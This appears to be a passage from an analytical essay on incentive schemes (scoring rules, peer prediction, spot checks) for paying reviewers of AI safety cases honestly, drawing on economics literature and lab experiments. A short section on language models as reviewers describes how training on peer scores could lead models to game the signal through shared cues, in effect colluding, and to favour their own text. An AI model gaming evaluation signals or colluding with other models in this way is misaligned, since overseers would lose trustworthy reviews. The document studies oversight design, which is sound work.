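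Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, looked for the rule that rewards effort most when every payment must lie between zero and a cap, after standard rules had failed to get students to mark one another's work carefully. Under the best rule, a graph of expected payment against the reviewer's belief is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the belief the reviewer holds before doing any work. In the example, a reviewer who answers "above 0.10" gets $100,000 if an incident occurs, and one who answers "below 0.10" gets $11,111 if none does. Someone who hasn't read the case expects $10,000 from either answer, and someone who has read it expects $17,111. Reading therefore raises the expected payment by $7,111, almost three times as much as under the Brier payment, and the fee is less than a fifth as large.

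But a bend at 0.10 doesn't suit a decision whose threshold is 0.05. A reviewer whose estimate ends up at 0.07 answers "below 0.10", and the decision-maker can't tell from that answer that the system should be blocked. If the payer moves the bend to 0.05, as in the V-shaped payment from the first section, reading is worth only $2,400. A reviewer who starts at 0.10 would answer "above" without reading, and that answer is already right whenever the case turns out to be unsound.

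The payer also has to know the starting belief. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) considers a payer who knows only a set of possibilities for what the work might reveal. It finds that quadratic rules (such as Brier's) and logarithmic rules are each best in some such situations.

Papireddygari and Waggoner remove the cap and look for the cheapest contract under limited liability. In the example, this contract has the same form as the rule that Li and colleagues found. To cover $40,000 of labour, it pays $562,500 for a correct "above" and $62,500 for a correct "below", which costs the payer $96,250 on average. A reviewer could expect $56,250 without opening the case, so the payer has to offer the $40,000 on top of that.

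Making reading worth a reviewer's labour is much harder when harm is rare. Suppose the reviewer initially puts the probability of an incident at 0.001, and reading moves it, in the same proportions as before, to 0.0002 or 0.0042. Under the Brier payment, reading then raises the reviewer's expected payment by 26 cents. The result of Li and colleagues implies that with a cap of $100,000, no proper rule could raise it by more than $100, even if reading revealed for certain whether an incident would occur. Covering $40,000 of labour would take a cap of at least $40 million.

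The cheapest contract without a cap would pay $62.4 million for a correct "above" and $62,500 for a correct "below". It would cost the payer only about $102,000 on average, because the payer would almost never owe the large prize. But a reviewer who has found the flaw must choose between a 0.42% chance of $62.4 million and a near-certain $62,500, and most people would take the $62,500. A cautious reviewer would therefore hide a small risk under this contract, whereas under the Brier payment the same reviewer would overstate it.

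Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how to adjust the payments for a reviewer whose dislike of risk is known. If it isn't known, the payment rule has to keep reviewers honest at every degree of risk aversion. They prove that any such rule either ignores the report, except when the reviewer reports complete certainty, or pays a fixed bonus when the outcome the reviewer called more likely occurs. With a fixed bonus and a rare harm, every reviewer would call "no incident" more likely, and the payer would learn nothing.

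### Waiting for the money

A delay weakens these incentives without biasing the report, as long as it reduces the value of every payment by the same proportion. Neyman notes that multiplying a proper rule by a positive number leaves it proper. If a reviewer values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the $2,560 gain from reading shrinks to $2,304, and the payer can offset this by raising K. A reviewer who would forfeit the payment by changing jobs will discount it further, so the contract should pay the people who did the work even after they leave the firm.

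A reviewer's report becomes biased if the date of payment depends on the outcome. Suppose the scoring period is five years, and the payer settles immediately after an incident but otherwise waits until the end. If there is an incident, the reviewer would then be paid after two and a half years on average. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that money is worth about 27% more to the reviewer than the same amount paid at the end, so a reviewer who believes the probability of an incident is 0.10 does best to report 0.12. The contract can avoid this by fixing a single payment date.

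The payer going bankrupt is a bigger worry, particularly if the payer is the developer, since a serious incident could ruin it. Suppose a reviewer believes the probability of an incident is 0.10 but sees only a 40% chance of being paid if one happens. Under the Brier payment, the reviewer then does best by reporting 0.043, which gets the system approved. Having an independent third party hold the money in escrow from the day both sides sign removes this problem but ties up the money. If the payer could otherwise earn 10% a year, tying up $100,000 for a year costs $10,000, about four times what reading the safety case is worth to the reviewer under the Brier payment.

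Escrow doesn't help if the harm is so large that money no longer matters. Suppose the reviewer's 0.10 probability of harm consists of a 0.02 chance of an ordinary incident and a 0.08 chance of a catastrophe after which nobody would collect a fee. The reviewer can be paid only if there is no catastrophe, so the report that maximizes their expected fee is 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022. That report gets the system approved, even though the reviewer sees a 0.08 chance of catastrophe.

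Paying part of the fee before deployment would help. Under the Brier payment, a reviewer who reports 0.10 receives at least $19,000, so the payer can hand over that amount at once and add $80,000 at the end if there has been no incident. A report of 0.05 would bring $9,750 at once and $90,000 later. The total for each outcome stays the same, but the payer owes nothing after a catastrophe. The scheme still depends on the reviewer valuing money now as much as money later, and a reviewer who believes 0.10 but reports 0.05 still loses only $250 on average.

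### How slowly a track record forms

If a single payment gives a weak incentive, a payer might instead hire reviewers who have been right before. But a record of safe deployments takes a long time to become informative. If each deployment had a 1% chance of an incident, the probability of 300 in a row without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. It therefore takes about 300 clean deployments to show, with 95% confidence, that the systems a reviewer approves fail less than 1% of the time. This follows the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n clean trials. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the reviewer would need about 3,000 clean deployments.

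At the DeepMind reviewers' pace of one review every three months, a team would take 75 years to reach 300. One incident would raise the number needed to about 470. The rule also assumes that the deployments are independent, which is doubtful when many products run on the same few models. If the correlation between any two outcomes were 0.1, the payer would learn about as much from 300 deployments as from ten independent ones.

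Comparing two reviewers is also hard. MacKay calculates that for events with roughly even odds, a forecaster whose probabilities are always off by ten percentage points has a 16% chance of outscoring a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

Comparing forecasts of rare events takes far more cases. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared a correct forecast of 1 in 1,000 with one a third as large, over 10,000 independent cases. They preferred one forecast only when a 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. The comparison would be undecided 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% with the logarithmic score. The correct forecast implies ten events on average, but under this rule the Brier score favours it only if there are at least 13.

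The payer has to score reviews of systems that caused no harm, even though each one provides very little information. Scoring only the reviews of systems that later caused harm would take less work, but *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that scoring forecasts only when an extreme event happens makes any proper scoring rule improper. A reviewer whose reports count only after an incident does best by always predicting one.

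### Scoring claims inside the safety case

The payer could instead score claims that are easier to test, such as whether a monitor will catch most staged attacks or whether the model will fail a harder version of a capability test. The payer can settle these claims within weeks, even if the decision-maker rejects the system.

The incentives are much stronger if the claims are truly uncertain. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks where two answers start out equally likely and work reveals either the correct one or nothing. If the work costs c and succeeds with probability s, the payer can make it worthwhile with a maximum payment of 2c/s. For a review that costs $40,000 and has a 50% chance of settling a claim, that is $160,000.

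When a safety case makes several claims, scoring the reviewer on only one can give a stronger incentive to do the work. Suppose there are ten claims, each equally likely to be true or false, and a review has a 10% chance of settling each. If the payer divides $100,000 equally among the claims and pays for each correct answer, doing the review raises the reviewer's expected pay by $5,000. Li and colleagues suggest letting the reviewer choose, after doing the work, which claim to be scored on. If the whole $100,000 depends on that claim, the review raises expected pay by about $32,600. But the reviewer may then look for whichever claim is easiest to settle, even if it matters little to safety.

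Claims in a strong safety case are also unlikely to start with a 50% chance of being true. In the seven-part argument that Barrett and colleagues examined, each part needed 99.3% confidence. With a cap of $100,000, no rule could make checking such a part worth more than $700.

This repair assumes that if the claims hold, the system is safe. One of the DeepMind reviewers' objections was to this assumption. The company had argued that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two disasters that required no stealth. In 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code. A payer who scored only the results of the stealth tests would have given the reviewers no reason to look for these examples.

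### Scoring near misses

Scoring forecasts of near misses as well as serious incidents can make it much more expensive for a reviewer to hide a small risk. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every serious incident, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident means a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss. Under the Brier payment, a reviewer who understates both chances a hundredfold loses about $980, compared with 10 cents if only incidents are scored.

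The payer has to assume that the ratio of near misses to serious incidents stays at 100 to 1 for the system under review. A flaw that causes frequent small errors may fit that assumption, but a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage does not. If such behaviour raised the chance of a serious incident to 0.05 and left the chance of a near miss at 0.10, an honest reviewer would still report 0.10 for near misses. The payer would divide by 100 and conclude that the risk of a serious incident was 1 in 1,000. The developer may also control what counts as a near miss in the records. Even at a low rate, false alarms would far outnumber serious incidents.

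### Pooling many cases

Adding up the scores from many cases makes luck matter less, but it doesn't by itself make any one case worth more attention. If reading each safety case is worth 26 cents, reading a hundred is worth $26.

If reviewers can choose their cases, paying them on their average score also encourages them to avoid uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average squared error of p(1 − p) should avoid every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know the probability exactly. A reviewer with an average squared error of 0.0475 should therefore turn down any system with a risk between 0.05 and 0.95, which covers nearly all the systems that the decision-maker would want to block. Assigning cases to reviewers prevents this.

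The payer could pay the whole reward as a single bonus for doing well across the pool. Hartline and colleagues find that either such a bonus or a capped sum of separate scores always comes within a constant factor of the best possible rule. Their result assumes that the tasks are independent and start at even odds, and that reviewers either learn the answer to a task or learn nothing about it.

For reviewers who hold beliefs in between, MacKay warns that a bonus triggered by a threshold destroys the incentive to be honest. Near the end of a tournament, players just behind the leader do best to exaggerate their forecasts and hope for luck. MacKay once protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. A safety reviewer just short of a bonus could likewise report zero risk for the last few systems and would probably avoid a penalty, since most of them will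 run without an incident.

### Deposits

Reviewers can pay a penalty if they deposit the money in advance. A deposit of $1.15 million would restore the $360 incentive under the logarithmic rule, but at a 10% annual return it would cost the reviewer $115,000 a year in lost earnings. Few independent experts could raise that much, and those who could might depend on the AI companies for the money. An insurer could provide the deposit instead, but the reviewer would then have little to lose unless the insurer checked the work or charged careless reviewers more.

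Deposits work better for rewarding effort when harm is fairly likely. In the contract that covers $40,000 of labour at a starting belief of 0.10, the payer could charge the reviewer a deposit of $56,250. On average, a reviewer who reads the case would get back $96,250, just enough to cover the deposit and the labour, and one who guesses would get back only the deposit. At a starting belief of 1 in 1,000, the deposit would be only slightly larger, at about $62,400, but the payer would have to set aside $62.4 million for the prize. Deposits also rely on the payer estimating the starting belief correctly. If incidents were half as common as the payer thought, a reviewer who knew this could profit by answering "below" every time without reading any safety cases.

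## Theory: scoring reviewers against one another

When harm is rare, hidden or years away, the payer can score a reviewer against a colleague who judged the same safety case. The colleague's report is available as soon as the review ends, even for blocked systems, so the payer can work out the fee without anyone deploying the system. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) named this approach peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They meant it for cases where no objective outcome exists, where only interested parties can see it, where it comes too late to motivate anyone, or where the raters can affect it. For example, a member of an admissions committee who can veto a student can always make the outcome match her rating, and a reviewer whose report blocks a system has a similar power.

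Suppose 10% of systems are unsafe, and two reviewers each give a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each then calls 26% of systems unsafe (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). Both call the same system unsafe in 10% of cases and safe in 58%, so honest reviewers agree on 68% of systems.

### Predicting a colleague's verdict

Paying reviewers simply for agreeing would reward lying. A reviewer who finds a system unsafe expects her colleague to agree only 38% of the time (0.10/0.26), because so many systems are safe that most "unsafe" findings are mistakes. She would match her colleague 62% of the time by reporting "safe" instead.

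Miller and colleagues instead pay for how well a verdict predicts the colleague's verdict:

1. The reviewer reports a verdict.
2. The payer, who knows the base rate and the reviewers' accuracy, calculates how likely the colleague now is to say "unsafe". The probability is 0.385 if the reviewer said "unsafe" and 0.216 if she said "safe".
3. The payer scores that probability against the colleague's actual verdict, using a proper scoring rule.

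With the Brier payment and K = $100,000, the payments are:

| Reviewer's verdict | Paid if colleague says "unsafe" | Paid if colleague says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | $62,130 | $85,207 |
| "Safe" | $38,568 | $95,325 |

A reviewer who finds the system unsafe now loses about $2,800 on average by saying "safe", if her colleague is honest. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour.

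But two reviewers who always say "safe" are also in equilibrium. Each earns $95,325 every time, compared with an average of $81,305 for honest reviewers, and neither has to read the safety case. Miller and colleagues suggest scaling up the payments to outweigh conflicts of interest, and this deters a reviewer from lying when the other is honest. If approval is worth $5,000 to her, K has to exceed about $176,000. But at that K, each reviewer earns about $24,700 more when both always say "safe" than when both are honest, before counting what they gain from the approvals.

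The method also requires the payer and the reviewers to agree about the base rate of unsafe systems. Suppose a reviewer knows that this developer is unusually careful and that only 2% of its systems are unsafe. If she finds a flaw, she expects her colleague to say "unsafe" with probability 0.245. That is closer to the probability the payer would infer from a "safe" verdict (0.216) than from an "unsafe" one (0.385), so she expects to earn more by hiding the flaw. Miller and colleagues would have the payer ask reviewers for such background beliefs before they see the case.

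### Verdicts that are more common than predicted

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduces a scoring method that works without the payer knowing the base rate. Each reviewer gives a verdict and predicts what share of the other reviewers will say "unsafe". A verdict scores well if it is more common than the reviewers collectively predicted, and a second score rewards accurate predictions.

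In the example, honest reviewers who find a system unsafe predict that 38.5% of the others will say so, and those who find it safe predict 21.6%. If many reviewers judge an unsafe system, 80% say "unsafe", compared with an average prediction of only 35%. If the system is safe, 20% say "unsafe", compared with an average prediction of 25%. A reviewer who has found a flaw still thinks there is a 69% chance that the system is safe. She does better by saying "unsafe" anyway, because she gains a lot if the system is unsafe and loses little if it is safe. The method therefore protects reviewers who expect to be in the minority.

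The reviewers must still share the same starting beliefs, and there must be very many of them. With one colleague, the actual share of "unsafe" verdicts can only be 0 or 100%. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, note that Prelec's guarantee requires the number of people judging each item to grow without limit, which would be unaffordable at $40,000 a review. A later version works for small groups, but it pays the maximum to reviewers who all blindly give the same verdict.

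### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh need only a few reviewers per case, but each reviewer must judge several cases. The idea is that reviewers who always say "safe" agree just as often about two different systems as about the same one. The payer therefore rewards agreement on the same case and subtracts the agreement to be expected between verdicts on different cases. For honest reviewers the average score is

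0.68 − (0.26² + 0.74²) = 0.68 − 0.615 = 0.065.

Two reviewers who always say "safe" score 1 − 1 = 0. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, in their model, no equilibrium pays more than careful, honest work.

The margin of 0.065 is small, though. Suppose the payer pays $100,000 times the score, and the decision-maker approves a system only if both reviewers say "safe". Honest reviewers each earn $6,480 per case, and 58% of systems are approved. If both switch to always saying "safe", they lose the $6,480 but the other 42% are approved too. They gain from switching if an approval is worth more than about $15,400 to each of them. If only one reviewer switched, an approval would have to be worth about $40,500 to her, because her honest colleague would still block many of the systems she passed. A shared interest in approval is therefore much more dangerous than a private one, and reviewers who depend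 on the same developer for work share that interest.

The cost of labour makes this worse. If a review costs $40,000, the payer might pay $1 million times the score, which leaves an honest reviewer $24,800 after costs. The common lie is then more profitable than honesty whenever an approval is worth more than about $59,000, far less than the $5 million of future business in the earlier example.

Dasgupta and Ghosh propose a remedy for lazy agreement. If there is any chance that a reviewer's colleague is a trusted person who reports honestly and does better than a coin toss, careful honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. But if everyone else always says "safe" and the chance of meeting the trusted person is 1%, honest work raises the expected payment by only $648, even when the payment is $1 million times the score, so the payer would have to offer enormous payments to cover the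 labour.

Their model also assumes that all cases come from the same pool and that a reviewer who makes no effort does no better than a coin toss. But a reviewer of AI systems can learn something from the developer's name alone.

### Predicting another team's forecast

Reciprocal scoring uses probabilities or quantities instead of verdicts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide people with good forecasting records into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median. Scoring doesn't require an outcome, so the question can be about something that will never happen, such as the effect of a policy that no government adopts. A payer could ask for the probability of an incident if a system were deployed and still score the answer after blocking the deployment.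 In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the method for long-range scenarios that are hard to score in the ordinary way.

The method relies on good forecasters expecting one another to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium. Only the last remains an equilibrium if one of the three always works hard, the others know that someone in the group does, and all expect hard work to lead to the same answer.

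Karger and colleagues list four ways the method could still fail. Forecasters may expect the other team to be biased and adjust their answers to match. They may be lazy, or agree on an answer with a friend on the other team. They may also know something that the other team doesn't, which is probably the most serious problem for safety reviews.

Suppose the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had worked as two teams of three. One reviewer finds a flaw that raises her probability of harm from 0.02 to 0.42. She thinks each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it and would share it with teammates. The other team then has a 73% chance (0.9³) of missing it, so her best prediction of its forecast is about 0.13. If the other team had 50 people, as in an example from Karger and colleagues, its chance of missing the flaw would be only 0.5%, and she would report almost exactly what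 she believes. But two teams of that size would need 100 qualified reviewers with full access, which few safety cases will ever have.

### Treating a colleague as a faulty test

Liu and Chen extend their surrogate scoring rule, which corrects a payment for the errors of a verifying test, to cases where the only "test" is a colleague's report. In their dominant truth serum, the payer first has to estimate how often colleagues are wrong without ever seeing the truth. The payer gives each case to three reviewers and counts how often one says "unsafe", how often two both say it and how often all three do. In the example these shares are 26%, 10% and 5.84%. If e1 is the reviewers' miss rate and e0 their false-alarm rate, then

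0.1 × (1 − e1) + 0.9 × e0 = 0.26

0.1 × (1 − e1)² + 0.9 × e0² = 0.10

0.1 × (1 − e1)³ + 0.9 × e0³ = 0.0584

and the only solution is e1 = e0 = 0.2. The payer puts these rates into the surrogate formula and scores each reviewer against a randomly chosen colleague.

The payer doesn't need to know that 10% of systems are unsafe. They can calculate that figure from the same three shares, as long as they know whether more or less than half of all systems are unsafe. They need to know this because the reports would be identical if 90% of systems were unsafe and every reviewer said the opposite of what they found.

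Honesty is "dominant" in the sense that it is a reviewer's best strategy whatever the other reviewers do, as long as their reports contain some information. If they all say "safe" every time, the estimated error rates add up to 1 and everyone gets nothing. Liu and Chen assume that each reviewer follows the same strategy and has the same error rates on every case. They prove that no scheme of this kind can make honesty strictly dominant for reviewers who may vary their strategy from case to case. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a reviewer who is honest about most systems but lies for one favoured client.

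Having too few cases is also a problem. Even if the payer knew the base rate exactly, the miss rate estimated from 100 cases would have a standard error of about 33 percentage points. Reducing that error to five points would take more than 4,000 safety cases with three reviewers each.

### Shared cues and shared mistakes

All these schemes treat agreement beyond what chance would produce as a sign that reviewers have observed the same truth, but reviewers could also agree because they looked at the same irrelevant feature. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays by length or formatting, which they can judge at a glance. Reviewers of safety cases could rely on the developer's name or on a popular AI tool's assessment of the document.

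The table applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula to four strategies that two reviewers might share. The tool in the third row is right 80% of the time, as are the reviewers.

| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same case | Agreement across cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Always say "safe" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the same AI tool | 1 | 0.615 | 0.385 |
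| Say "unsafe" if the developer's name is in the second half of the alphabet (half of all cases) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sorting developers by name pays almost eight times as much as honest reviewing. Copying the tool pays six times as much, although it gives the decision-maker no more information than one honest reviewer would. If a reviewer finds a flaw that the tool missed and her colleague copies the tool, reporting the flaw lowers her score by 0.52, which is a loss of $52,000 if she is paid $100,000 times her score.

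The dominant truth serum is vulnerable too, because it assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose all reviewers flag the same randomly chosen 10% of systems as unsafe. The share flagged by any one reviewer, by any two together and by any three together is then 10%, so the equations give error rates of zero even though the verdicts are random.

Gao and colleagues prove that no formula can rule this out if the payer relies only on the reviewers' reports and doesn't know how their information is distributed. Of any two kinds of information that reviewers could report in equilibrium, one pays at least as well as the other. That one might be the irrelevant cue and the other the result of careful study, and the payer can't tell which is which from the reports. If careful study also takes effort, every reviewer prefers the cue.

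Reviewers can make the same mistake without intending to cheat. If they trained at the same few companies, read the same papers and use the same tests, they may all overlook the same danger. The payments then reward them for their shared mistake, and the decision-maker sees a reassuring consensus.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, offer a partial solution. Their example is the question of which American state is closest to Africa. Most people say Florida, and an expert who knows that it is Maine also knows what most people will say. Their schemes ask experts for their own answer and for a prediction of what less careful people would answer. The payer can then reward agreement among experts that the less careful answer doesn't explain. In a safety review, each reviewer might give a verdict and predict the verdict of someone who had read only the summary,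 or of a standard AI tool.

This gives reviewers a reason to look beyond the tool. But the payer must either know which kinds of information are easy to get and which are valuable, or learn this from many cases. The fix also relies on the more careful reviewers knowing about the common error, since reviewers who haven't noticed a danger can't report that others would miss it.

### Language models as reviewers

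Some of these assumptions are easier to meet if the reviewers are language models. A payer can run a model on thousands of old safety cases, which would be far too expensive with human experts. The payer can also keep the model's weights and instructions fixed, which makes it more plausible that its strategy and error rates stay the same from case to case, as Liu and Chen require. The payer can also delete the developer's name from the documents, or give two models different parts of the evidence.

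Independence is harder to achieve because two copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, and models from different companies may share much of their training text. Della Penna warns that a language model judge may favour text it wrote itself. Such a preference would make copies agree more often without making either more accurate.

Unlike a paid expert, a model has no use for a fee, so the score has to serve as a training signal, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If a shared cue scores 0.5 and honest judgement 0.065, training could lead the models to use the cue without any intent to collude. For models, the proofs that honesty is an equilibrium show only that an honest group has no incentive to become dishonest. They don't guarantee that training will produce an honest group.

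### Collusion

Miller and colleagues suggest balancing the payments, so that whatever one reviewer gains comes out of the others' fees. With at least three reviewers, the group then can't increase its total fees by colluding. But three reviewers who agree to say "safe" still save $40,000 of labour each, and they may all want the approval.

The payer can also choose each reviewer's comparison partner at random after everyone has reported, which makes it harder for two friends to arrange matching answers. The payer can detect some collusion from suspicious patterns, since honest reviewers in the example would agree ten times in a row only about 2% of the time. But colluding reviewers can occasionally disagree on purpose, and honest reviewers who share a tool will produce the same suspicious pattern. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest bringing in an outside expert when the reports look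 odd, which means checking at least some cases independently.

### Spot checks with a flat payment

If the payer can check some cases anyway, comparing reviewers with one another may be unnecessary. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed. Gao and colleagues compared two schemes in which the payer checks a random share of cases and pays for those according to how well the reviewer's verdict matches the checker's. For the remaining cases, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other pays a flat fee. They proved that, under certain conditions, the peer-prediction scheme needs at least as many checks as the flat-fee scheme.

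Suppose a check always reveals the truth and a review costs the reviewer $40,000. In checked cases, the payer pays $1 million times the Dasgupta and Ghosh score, with the checker as the colleague. In other cases, it pays a flat fee. When checked, an honest reviewer scores 0.108 on average and so earns an average of $108,000, while one who always says "safe", or who follows the alphabet, scores zero. Honest work is worthwhile if the chance of a check times $108,000 is at least $40,000, so the payer has to check about 37% of cases.

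If the payer uses peer prediction in the unchecked cases, the reviewers can earn $500,000 per case by following the alphabet but only $64,800 by being honest. The payer has to check about 87% of cases to make honesty the better-paid equilibrium. Multiplying all the payments by five lowers the share that must be checked to about 7% with the flat fee, but only to about 82% with peer prediction, because the reward for following the alphabet also grows.

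The proof follows the same reasoning. The payer can make honesty the best equilibrium in two ways. It can break up the lazy equilibrium, so that a reviewer prefers to work carefully even while everyone else follows the cue. That reviewer gives up the reward for agreeing with the group, so the checks have to make up for this loss as well as the labour. Or the payer can keep the lazy equilibrium but make honesty pay more. The checks then have to outweigh the higher payments that lazy reviewers collect in unchecked cases. A flat fee is the same for lazy and honest reviewers, so the checks have to cover only the labour. It also makes honesty dominant, since nobody's payment depends on what other reviewers do.

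The theorem applies only if reviewers have a low-effort cue that they can follow in equilibrium. Following the cue must also pay every reviewer at least as well as honesty when careful work takes no effort and there are no checks. Gao and colleagues showed that a long list of schemes, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's, meets these conditions if all reviewers see the same cue and it is equally likely to indicate each possible verdict. The list leaves out the original method of Miller and colleagues, which requires the payer to know how reviewers' information is distributed, and Prelec's method, which requires an unlimited number of reviewers.

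The comparison also sets a high standard for peer prediction, because the honest equilibrium must pay every reviewer at least as much as any other equilibrium. A payer who trusts reviewers to choose the honest equilibrium needs no checks. Gao and colleagues also ignore what the payer spends on rewards, which makes sense for grades or points but less sense for fees of $1 million. The theorem covers only checks whose frequency doesn't depend on the reviewers' reports.

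Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown drop that last restriction in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019). In the simpler scheme they study, a reviewer gets a fixed reward for matching a checker who is as fallible as the reviewers, and nothing otherwise. This can't work in the example if the payer checks every verdict equally often, because a reviewer who finds a system unsafe expects the checker to say "safe" 62% of the time, which is the original problem with paying for agreement.

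Zarkoob and colleagues show that making the chance of a check depend on the reviewer's own verdict solves this problem and reduces the checker's work. With a $1 million reward and a $40,000 review, the payer would check about 91% of "unsafe" verdicts and 32% of "safe" ones. Reviewers can be paid only if they are checked, so they need a higher chance of a check when they give the unpopular verdict. A safety regulator would probably want to check "safe" verdicts more often instead. The payer could create the same incentive by checking 32% of all verdicts and paying about $2.85 million for a matching "unsafe", which takes even less checking but needs a much larger reward.

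## Laboratory experiments on payment for honest reports

Nobody can check whether a safety reviewer's report matches what the reviewer believes. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell participants the true probability of an event and then ask them to report it, so any other answer is either a mistake or a deliberate misreport. Most recent experiments of this kind use a version of the Brier payment that should give even cautious people a reason to report honestly.

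### Paying in chances of a prize

The binarized scoring rule is meant to stop cautious reviewers from moving their reports towards 0.50, as they would under the Brier payment. The prize is fixed, and the report determines the chance of winning it. A reviewer who reports a probability r of an incident wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if an incident occurs and 1 − r² if none does.

With a prize of $100,000, a reviewer who believes the probability of an incident is 0.10 and reports that figure has a 19% chance of winning if an incident occurs and a 99% chance if none does, or 91% overall. Reporting 0.05 while still believing 0.10 lowers the overall chance to 90.75%. Because the reviewer gets either $100,000 or nothing, they should want the highest overall chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

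Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, traces the idea to Leonard Savage and credits the binarized form to Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui in 2013. He points out that the rule still assumes people correctly combine their own belief with the stated chances, as in 0.10 × 19% + 0.90 × 99% = 91%. He notes that experiments have mostly found that people don't, but that scoring rules looked like an exception. Hossain and Okui had found that the binarized rule produced better reports than the ordinary Brier payment. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed their results using a separate group of people for each rule.

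The binarized rule doesn't remove the influence of a reviewer's other interests. An approval worth $5,000 to the reviewer still far outweighs a change of a quarter of a percentage point in the chance of winning $100,000. A reviewer who would value the prize twice as much after an incident still does best to report 0.18 instead of an honest 0.10.

### What participants did when they saw the numbers

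*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarized rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh, with about 60 in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the participants knew the chance of red, for example 3 in 10. Their first task was to report that chance. The prize was $8, and participants earned about $20 on average, including $8 for turning up, for a session of just over an hour.

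In the main version, the experimenters told participants that an accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning. As participants moved a slider to choose a report, the screen showed their chance of winning the prize if the urn was red and if it was blue. Even so, 41.5% of the reports were false, and these were off by an average of 17 percentage points. Only 15% of participants reported the true chance in all ten rounds.

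Other groups faced the same payment rule but received different information about it. The last two columns of the table leave out rounds in which the true chance was 50%.

| What participants learned about the rule | False reports, all rounds | False reports, true chance not 50% | Reports shifted towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is best, with full figures | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
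| Honesty is best, with a description in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Honesty is best, and nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

With full figures, false reports more often moved towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference between the first and last rows is much clearer, as people who saw the figures shifted their reports towards 50% almost five times as often as people who didn't. Confusion about the question therefore can't be the main cause. Another group saw their chances of winning only after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

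The figures make a false report look attractive. Suppose the chance of red is 80%. Reporting 70% instead cuts the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Overall, the false report lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, or eight cents on average. Some participants wrote that they liked reporting 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

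Danz and colleagues found no sign that dislike of risk explained the pattern, since participants' choices in separate gambles didn't predict who misreported. They also offered 162 people the same pairs of lotteries without asking about beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the chance of red was 20%, about half chose a pair that corresponded to a report closer to 50%.

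The ordinary Brier payment did no better at making people respond correctly to the figures. In an online experiment with 60 people in each group, 39.2% of reports were false when participants saw the figures and 25.6% when they didn't. These percentages again exclude cases where the true chance was 50%.

### What the pull towards the centre would do to a safety review

The shift was larger for probabilities further from 50%. Danz and colleagues estimated that reports moved about 15% of the way to 50% when the true chance was 30% or 70%, and about 29% of the way when it was 20% or 80%. If a safety reviewer who believed the probability was 0.03 shifted their report by similar fractions, they would report between 0.10 and 0.17, and the decision-maker would block a system that should pass.

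That is far outside the range of the experiment, so the figures are only illustrative, but the temptation does grow as the event gets rarer. A reviewer who believes the probability of an incident is 0.01 but reports 0.11 raises the chance of winning the prize from 2% to 21% if there is an incident, and lowers it from 99.99% to about 98.8% if there isn't. With a $100,000 prize, misreporting costs the reviewer $1,000 on average, which some reviewers might pay to avoid looking foolish after an incident.

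This bias towards the centre makes systems look more dangerous, whereas a reviewer's hope of repeat business makes them look safer. The two effects can't be relied on to cancel out, because the bias towards the centre is largest in reports about the safest systems, while a reviewer who wants a system approved has a reason to report a risk just below the threshold and no lower.

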